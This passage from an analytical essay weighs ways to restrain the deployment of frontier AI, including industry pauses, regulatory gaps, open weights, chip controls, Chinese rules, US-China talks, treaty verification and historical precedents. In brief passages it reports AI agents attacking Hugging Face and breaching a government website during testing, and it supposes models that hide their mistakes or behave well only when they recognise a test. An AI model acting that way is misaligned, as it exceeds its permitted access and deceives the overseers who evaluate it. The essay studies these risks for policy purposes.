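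All of these restraints start with a measure of capability or with a new, more capable model, but they differ in what ends them. Under Pachocki's limits, developers who can't tell what their models are doing can't advance further, so doubt keeps the restraint in force, as it would under Carlsmith's proposal for the burden of proof. The pacing powers in the draft SAFE AI Act could work the same way if officials chose to use them like this. The waiting period is the easiest to define, but it ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not researchers have resolved their doubts.

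A perplexity limit would also apply to training, so it could restrain a system its developer never meant to release. It would not restrain models already below the limit, including those that attacked real targets in 2026.

No company is publicly known to have held back a system under a joint agreement. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, and Anthropic also acted alone when it postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January. That delay is separate from Anthropic's pause on general releases. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

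In the two-company example, a company whose competitor deploys always does worse by holding back than by deploying too. Companies held back alone in 2026 anyway, so the real payoffs for doing so must have been better than those in the example, at least for a few weeks. A joint agreement is meant to make a much longer wait possible.

### Would an agreement protect the leaders?

A company that is ahead has a reason to favor a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

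Costs would also fall more heavily on small companies. If resident evaluators and compulsory tests cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.25% of revenue for the invented company with $20 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. Amodei proposes applying the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare the start-up until it became a serious competitor.

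A limit on capability also binds the leading company first. If the leader is six months ahead when it stops at the limit, a competitor that keeps up its pace will draw level six months later, though nobody could overtake the leader. Such a limit would therefore be a poor way for one company to protect its position, but it could benefit the established companies as a group. They could spend less on training, no newcomer could surprise them with a better model, and customers would have to make do with the models already on sale.

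A genuine safety agreement and a cartel could look alike for some time. They would be easier to tell apart if the agreement didn't cover prices or customers, and if someone other than the members decided where the limit was and when to lift it. Larsen and colleagues support perplexity limits provided a reasonable third party adjudicates them, and they note that Pachocki doesn't say who that would be.

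## Where rules do not reach: other countries, open weights and internal use

Even if a limit bound every leading American developer, AI agents whose alignment is in doubt could come into use in other ways. Suppose European regulators ask the maker of the hypothetical coding agent to wait three months while they examine its tendency to hide mistakes. Meanwhile, the company could sell the agent outside Europe or give it only to its own engineers, and European customers could download a Chinese model instead. Economists use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for moving or restructuring an activity so that a weaker rule, or none, applies.

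### One product for the world, or a launch without Europe

Strict rules sometimes spread beyond the places that adopt them. A company that must follow European rules to sell to Europeans may find it cheaper to make one compliant product for everyone than to make two, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in this way. Frontier models seem likely to follow this pattern, because developers would not want to train a separate model for Europe, and a risk analysis written for European regulators applies equally to the same model elsewhere. Governments can also copy one another. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has extra safety duties for models above a compute threshold, as Europe's does.

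Companies are much less likely to extend one country's delay to other countries than its paperwork. Suppose Europe provides a quarter of the hypothetical agent's $2 billion annual profit. Waiting three months would cost the company $125 million if it waited only in Europe and $500 million if it waited everywhere. When a rule changes the product, a company can save money by selling the same version worldwide. A delay doesn't change the product, so the company would save $375 million by launching on schedule outside Europe.

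Companies have often gone ahead without Europe:

| Product | What happened in Europe | Did it change elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | Offline in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data | Partly: all users got a setting that keeps their chats out of training |
| Meta AI (2024) | Meta postponed the launch and brought out a text-only version in March 2025 | No known change |
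| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024) | Arrived about five months after the American launch | No known change |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images (2024) | The licence excludes companies and residents of the EU | No known change |

Italy's ban on ChatGPT comes closest to a Brussels effect, though OpenAI may have planned the new setting anyway. In the other cases, the company skipped the market or entered it late. OpenAI also left out most of Europe when it launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. These disputes mainly concerned privacy and competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about safety duties. Still, no developer is publicly known to have delayed a model worldwide because of the AI Act.

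Keeping a product out of Europe protects Europeans reasonably well if the concern is what Meta does with their photos. It would protect them much less from an AI agent with the wrong goals, which could attack a hospital in Lyon from a server in Ohio. Closing this gap would require the same delay in release in every large market at once.

### Selling from abroad

A developer could also try to avoid a country's rules by serving its people over the internet from abroad. On paper this doesn't work in the EU, because the AI Act covers foreign developers that put a model on the EU market, and some foreign systems whose output people use there. A foreign developer of general-purpose models must usually appoint a representative in the EU.

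Rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before the order, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's model and run it themselves.

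A fine of 3 percent of turnover does little to deter a developer with no European staff, property or bank account. Google or OpenAI would take such a fine seriously, so ignoring the rules is mostly an option for companies that don't need the European market. Regulators can still put pressure on app stores, payment companies and cloud providers, since these usually do have local offices.

### Weights that nobody can recall

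When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June, the company could switch them off within hours because it ran them on computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy, but it cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

A downloadable model can match the dangerous abilities of a withheld one within months. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In September, an American frontier developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to a joint report of two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anyone could strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according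 to the same report.

Open weights are mainly a misuse problem, but they matter for alignment too. Developers partly make up for doubts about a model's goals by using filters and monitoring what it does. A downloaded copy has only the monitoring that its new owner sets up. If researchers later found that the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, nobody could withdraw the copies already downloaded.

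The EU's AI Act covers open-source models, though it exempts them from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. It is weaker on what happens after publication. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At $2 per hour for a high-end chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed, $5,000 buys about 3.6 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thousandth of that amount. A customer could therefore remove every safeguard and remain far below the one-third limit.

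The surest remedy is to require developers to prove that a model is safe before they publish its weights, since no remedy works well afterwards. This requirement would also end much of the independent research on frontier models, which depends on having the weights. In the United States, the August framework excludes open models.

### American companies on Chinese models

If a rule kept the invented agent off the market, its customers might turn to a foreign one. The House investigation gives the best picture so far of how easily they could. Among its findings, IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and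 deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use these models.

The two Republican chairmen who wrote the report compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. Models may be harder to remove in one respect, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

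The investigation found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. No company seems to have switched to escape a safety rule. This is unsurprising, since hardly any American rule has kept a model off the market for long. The report is therefore good evidence that customers can switch, but weak evidence that regulation would make them do so. A chatbot that rebooks holidays is also far less capable than an APS system. The argument about switching would matter much more to Carlsmith's premise if open models reached that level soon after closed ones, and the five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model suggest they might.

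The chairmen want the United States to develop its own open models. That would reduce dependence on China, but it would also create more models that nobody can withdraw after release.

### Why governments try to control chips

Every route described so far depends on somebody having enough computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why this makes chips attractive to control. Officials can count them and deny them to particular buyers. Large clusters are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the best chips. Model weights have none of these properties, because they are files that any number of people can easily copy.

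Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent them in a third country. On 19 November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, closed much of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips, anywhere in the world, will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or whose owners are. Data centres that already provided such computing power have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

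"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A developer that stayed below the threshold could not train a frontier model there in any useful time.

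Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. A server with eight H200s can hold a very large open model and serve many users at once, so 760 chips could run about 95 copies. The threshold counts chips in a single data centre or in several that are linked to work as one. Training a model across unlinked sites is difficult, but someone who wanted more copies of an existing model could rent a few hundred chips at each site without reaching the threshold. Chip controls therefore restrict training much more effectively than use, and they do nothing about weights people have already downloaded.

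US chip curbs do seem to slow Chinese developers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the restrictions have already delayed GLM-5.5, from Zhipu's Z.AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also made distillation (training one model on another's answers) harder, so it is difficult to know how much of the delay comes from the chip curbs.

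Distillation also limits the effect of chip controls, since it lets a developer get more ability from less computing. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the growing use of distillation in China could undercut the American restrictions. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed. China is building its own chips too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind, though he has an obvious interest in believing so.

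The controls do not currently depend on alignment. The November rule applies according to where a customer is headquartered, so a Chinese developer with excellent evidence that its model was safe would face the same restriction as one without such evidence. An American developer without it can buy as many chips as it can afford. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing export restrictions.

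Export licences could enforce a safety rule, though. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS issued in January, caps shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires the buyer to screen remote users. A licence could also require a safety case or access for evaluators. Slowing Chinese developers could help indirectly. Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model if no competitor will soon have one, and a longer American lead makes that condition easier to meet, though the company might still not use its lead to wait.

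The November rule tightened controls on chips but removed a control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, had required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration had already announced that it would not enforce it.

### China's own rules

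Chinese AI companies also have to answer to a regulator, which companies that resist regulation often overlook when they warn that China will win the race if they have to slow down. In one respect, Chinese law is stricter than European or American law. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a service open to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, a chatbot must do both before it launches. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

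The tests mostly concern what a model writes. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens the political system, and requires at least 90 percent of a sample of answers to be acceptable. The invented coding agent would probably do well on such a test. Its developer might not have to test it, because the measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exemption covers internal use and services sold only abroad.

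China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has listed the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI systems since its 2024 version. In September 2025 a national standards committee, guided by the cyberspace administration, published version 2.0, which expands on that risk but is voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but sets no threshold for frontier models.

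The Chinese government also wants agents in use quickly. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan also promotes open-source AI. The House report describes open weights as a strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

A developer that moved to China to avoid regulation would still face plenty of it, and the Chinese government can stop a product with far less legal argument than Washington needed in June. China probably has no rule triggered by doubts about alignment, though that could change quickly if the leadership became worried. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would slow the spread of open weights from China.

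### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China had tried to talk about AI before, at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations in Geneva were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

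Talks resumed in 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue during Trump's visit in May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for AI incidents and planned a round of the dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

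The main result of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was an agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement would matter if a misaligned system ever controlled missiles, but it does not restrict what companies deploy. It is unclear whether the separate round of dialogue planned for November took place.

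The incident channel could be more useful, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory could attack systems in another country, which may suspect that the attack was deliberate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what either side must do after an alert. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, American officials would have had to decide for themselves whether to contact the Chinese government.

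### Systems that stay inside the company

Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before customers got the model, but laws about releases are based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when customers get it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that was not yet on sale. EconoTimes reports that in June another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

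Developers also have good reason to use their best models internally first, because a model that speeds up AI research is very valuable to them and using it in-house reveals nothing to competitors. Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally when it wrote its August risk report. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned that such use could start a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems while outsiders know very little about it.

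Suppose regulators forbid the sale of the coding agent and its maker gives it to 2,000 of its own engineers. Carlsmith's definition would count this internal use as deployment. The agent can now edit the code that trains and monitors its successor, which may be a more influential position than any customer would have given it. The ban could even speed up the company's research. If the company had used 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for research, it could multiply its research computing by two and a half by moving all of them to research. Six months of this might be enough, though the company couldn't continue forever without the revenue that pays for the chips.

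The EU's AI Act has a large gap for internal use. Its preamble excludes a developer's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe should also assess its risks during development, so the gap is largest for models the developer never plans to sell. An agent that builds the company's next product is arguably essential to that product, but no court has considered the point. If the work happens in San Francisco, the EU may have no authority over it anyway.

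California's SB 53 does cover internal use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from it, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but the state can't stop the work. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would grow by almost 80 percent between quarterly summaries.

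Among the federal proposals, the draft SAFE Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act cover internal use, while the MONITOR Act covers release. If the greatest danger comes from systems that help to build their successors, whether a law covers internal use may matter more than the size of any fine. Companies object, with some justification, that they have to run a model to find out whether it is safe. A workable rule would have to distinguish a sealed test from giving an agent real work and real passwords. The 2026 incidents show how easily a sealed test can turn into real use, since in several of them someone had left an internet connection open.

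### An international limit, and how to check it

A limit that applied in every country, and to training as well as release, would close most of these routes. Existing international bodies can't impose one. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments, but neither can restrict a model. The same year, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, emphasizing sharing the technology more than stopping it. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

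Other proposals go much further. In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Unresolved doubt would keep the ban in place, as it would under Carlsmith's burden of proof. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects disaster without a halt, published a draft treaty. Its members, led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

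The registration threshold is low so that a cheat who stayed below it would gain little. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But a secret room of servers would be much harder for inspectors to find than a secret frontier data centre, because 16 chips use only about 20 kilowatts, while 100,000 need a power supply that electricity companies would notice and satellite images would show.

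Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. If a country registered a million chips and secretly used 1 percent of them for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips. If the country used only 0.1 percent, the chance would fall to 26 percent. Inspectors could also arrive too late, because 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about three days and then return to permitted work.

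In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to detect a forbidden training run months later without watching every chip. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the snapshots matched. The chips would need hardware or software that their owners couldn't tamper with, and governments would have to trust that inspectors weren't stealing the weights.

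Such checks would work best for limits on training. Once a model's weights exist, a country could run them on ordinary-looking hardware. Better methods would also keep reducing the computing power needed to train new models, so the thresholds would have to fall over time. Inspectors would still be measuring computing power, and would know no more about a model's goals than its developer does.

Neither government is close to accepting inspections like these. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow steps such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing. Those steps alone would not restrain any deployment, but they could give the two countries some shared tests and a few officials who know one another. Negotiators would need both if they had to write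 a treaty in a hurry after an accident.

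## What other technologies show, and the case that restraint could backfire

A worldwide limit on AI checked by inspectors would be new, but people have held back many other technologies. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that such restraint is common and that her colleagues in AI safety were wrong to dismiss it as radical. Worries about safety or ethics have slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. She gives the example of strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s until the 2000s.

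She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

These examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is valuable. They are weaker evidence of how often people hold back, because Grace chose them as cases of restraint. Restraint did not last with leaded petrol. Workers making the additive died in 1924 and its maker suspended sales, but a government committee found no grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. People tend to forget the dangerous machines that nobody built, though, so any list of precedents probably leaves out some cases where restraint succeeded.

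### Seven months without certain experiments

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, insisted that she stop because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

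In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other combined the DNA of animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied, although some prominent biologists disagreed. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California recommended restarting the work with precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the resulting guidelines a condition of its funding, and researchers it didn't fund followed them voluntarily. The NIH loosened the guidelines over the years as evidence about the risks came in.

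The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because scientists stopped before anyone was hurt and without a law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites it as evidence that researchers may accept bans on their own work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to the decades of research that followed without a documented public health incident. That record doesn't show that the precautions prevented an incident, since the experiments may have been safer than anyone knew in 1974.

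Some scientists lost more from the pause than others. In 1973 John Morrow, a student in the same laboratory as Mertz, helped Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer carry out the kind of gene-cloning experiment she had given up. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, with Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Licences eventually earned their universities about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the following year scientists at his university broke the new guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi takes these commercial races as a sign that the rules did little to control how people used the technology.

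Self-restraint of this kind is also rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that somewhat resemble AI development. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, respected scientists and journals supported it, and the government seemed ready to intervene. AI in late 2026 meets most of these conditions, but the field is no longer small, and developers can release a model without a journal's approval.

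The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar, did worse. It had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). This counts against the claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that early rules on biotechnology constrained bad actors.

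### Nobody has cloned a person

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within two weeks President Clinton banned federal funding for cloning humans, and in 1998 the Food and Drug Administration said that any attempt to clone a human would need its permission. Britain made human cloning a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban twice, but the Senate never did. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning.

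Despite these gaps, no confirmed human clone has been born in almost 30 years. Grace finds the wider restraint on altering human reproduction notable because countries adopted it without explicitly coordinating, even though, in her view, the technology could have made them more competitive.

The danger of cloning humans was clear before anyone tried it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died young or had serious defects. A clinic that produced a sick child would have faced prosecution and disgrace, and few customers wanted a clone. Society gave up little by holding back, especially after 2006, when researchers found another way to make the stem cells that some had hoped to get from cloned embryos.

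Gene editing shows how such a norm can fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, although nearly all his colleagues opposed this. His three-year prison sentence may have deterred others, but it came after the children were born. Carlsmith's argument likewise requires only some developers to deploy a dangerous system.

### A grounded aircraft and a suspended robotaxi

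A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. That December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had told pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft one day after the crash, Europe after two days and the FAA after three.

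The American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, and Boeing had to show that it had fixed the software before airlines could fly the plane commercially again. The grounding held because regulators control the airspace and no airline can secretly fly passengers in a grounded plane. It cost Boeing billions of dollars, which shows that a government can keep a very valuable product out of use for a long time. But before the second crash, regulators had let the plane keep flying despite an official estimate of many more deaths.

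The Cruise case is closer to AI agents because software drove the cars with no human at the wheel. California requires a permit to operate such cars. In August 2023 the state let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

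The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The department also said Cruise had at first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account. The company later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. It never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

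California could suspend Cruise without first winning a lawsuit because the company needed a permit to operate. The state's law on frontier models gives officials no such power. The suspension covered only Cruise, and its competitor Waymo kept carrying passengers in the same city.

### Where an AI agent falls

| Case | Was the danger visible before harm? | How many could go ahead? | What would they have gained by defying the restraint? |
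|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Suspected but never observed | A small, growing number of laboratories | Scientific credit and, later, patents |
| Human cloning | Yes, in animals | Many laboratories, in principle | Little, with a high risk of disgrace |
| 737 MAX | Not clearly until the first crash | One manufacturer and dozens of airlines | Very little, because regulators would notice at once |
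| Cruise | Partly, from earlier incidents | Two companies with permits for paid driverless rides in the city | Some revenue, but police could stop the cars |
| AI agent of doubtful alignment | Partly, from tests and incidents | A few frontier developers, then many more | Potentially enormous, and internal use is hard to detect |

The danger from AI agents is easier to see than the danger from recombinant DNA was, but harder to see than the fault in the 737 MAX. Agents have already attacked real targets, which is stronger evidence than Berg's committee had. But a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave better because it is being inspected. Engineers also can't yet find the fault in a model and show that they have removed it, as Boeing eventually did with its software.

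The number of developers at the frontier is still small, which favours restraint. That small number would matter less once others could download a comparable model. The closest comparison would then be human cloning, where any of many laboratories could have gone ahead. Restraint held there largely because hardly anyone wanted cloning, and far more people want coding agents.

Companies in all four cases had far less to gain by going ahead than AI companies do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with such commitments can afford a six-week delay much more easily than an indefinite one.

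However, a bad enough system would also harm whoever built it. Grace uses a simple two-player race to show how this changes the incentives. A player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a chance *d* of a disaster, in which each player loses ten units and neither gains anything. A player who builds alone then gets 9 − 20*d* on average, while each gets nothing if neither builds. If both build, each gets −1 − 10*d* on average, while a player who holds back when the other builds gets −10.

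If the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Between 45 and 90 percent, each should copy the other, and above 90 percent neither should build. Few people put the danger as high as 45 percent. The typical machine-learning researcher in the survey Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent, a range in which both players in this game should build.

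But Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and losing everything is surely worse than losing ten units. If disaster means losing 100 units, the lower limit falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent. Developers could therefore have good selfish reasons to hold back at levels of risk that many researchers already consider plausible, but only if they believe the risk is real.

### How restraint could make things worse

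Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose strict regulation. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes their case through four short stories. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has undiscovered dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on the model's slightly worse recognition of faces with tattoos or piercings, because the regulator won't approve the model until she fixes this problem.

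The story is plausible, since most current rules concern misuse or what a model writes. But it assumes that a company has a fixed number of safety staff. If a rule takes up 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers, the other work suffers only if the company doesn't hire 30 more, though hiring may be hard because people who can investigate a model's goals are scarce. A rule aimed at alignment could also give the researcher in the story a legal reason to carry on. In reply to a similar worry, Grace says officials can slow a technology down without understanding it, because even ignorant rules cause delays. They probably can, but a delay spent on facial recognition does little to resolve a doubt about a model's goals.

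In another story, a frightened United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers move to India and Australia, China carries on, and within one to four years developers elsewhere who care less about safety are building equally dangerous systems. The speed depends largely on computing power. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability about every eight months. By that estimate, if the leader stopped completely, a competitor with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

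Progress would probably slow if the biggest laboratories closed, which would lengthen those times, though AI that does its own research could shorten them. The objection is therefore strong against a long halt in one country but weak against a delay of a few months. It also depends on the assumption that the new developers would be less careful. China has strict rules of its own, though doubts about alignment probably wouldn't trigger any of them.

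Critics also expect governments to exempt themselves. They point to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations while building thousands of warheads. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government can also push a company towards less restraint. The Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

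This is a serious gap, because a misaligned agent with access to weapons may be more dangerous than one that writes software. But governments could build military AI whether or not they regulate civilian AI. Regulation makes matters worse only if it moves talent and computing power into exempt projects, or if it leads people to think the problem has been dealt with. Armed forces also buy models from the same few companies as everyone else, so a limit on training those models would restrain military versions too, unless the law exempted them.

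The remaining worry is that regulation would concentrate power. In one of the stories, regulators approve large training runs for defence contractors and the biggest AI companies but turn down a small group studying how models work. In another, licensing outlaws the best open models, and three companies come to produce more than half of everything made in the United States. The second story is deliberately extreme, and rules that apply only to frontier developers would not cover the small group in the first. But those rules could still entrench the companies that already have approval, as critics of the White House's unpublished framework have complained.

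Carlsmith shares this worry, though mainly about international restraint. Within one country, he argues, a regulator can approve or reject a technology without controlling it, as the FAA certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries have no neutral body to do this. If the United States had to prove to an international agency that its next model was safe, it might have to reveal its methods to staff who could pass them to China. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their projects or letting one country enforce the rules on everyone, but either would create an extremely powerful institution. Policing secret research on better methods could also require frightening levels of surveillance. He also fears that democracies would give up a lead to authoritarian governments, and he criticises others in AI safety for being too reluctant to admit these drawbacks.

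### Whether holding back is worth it

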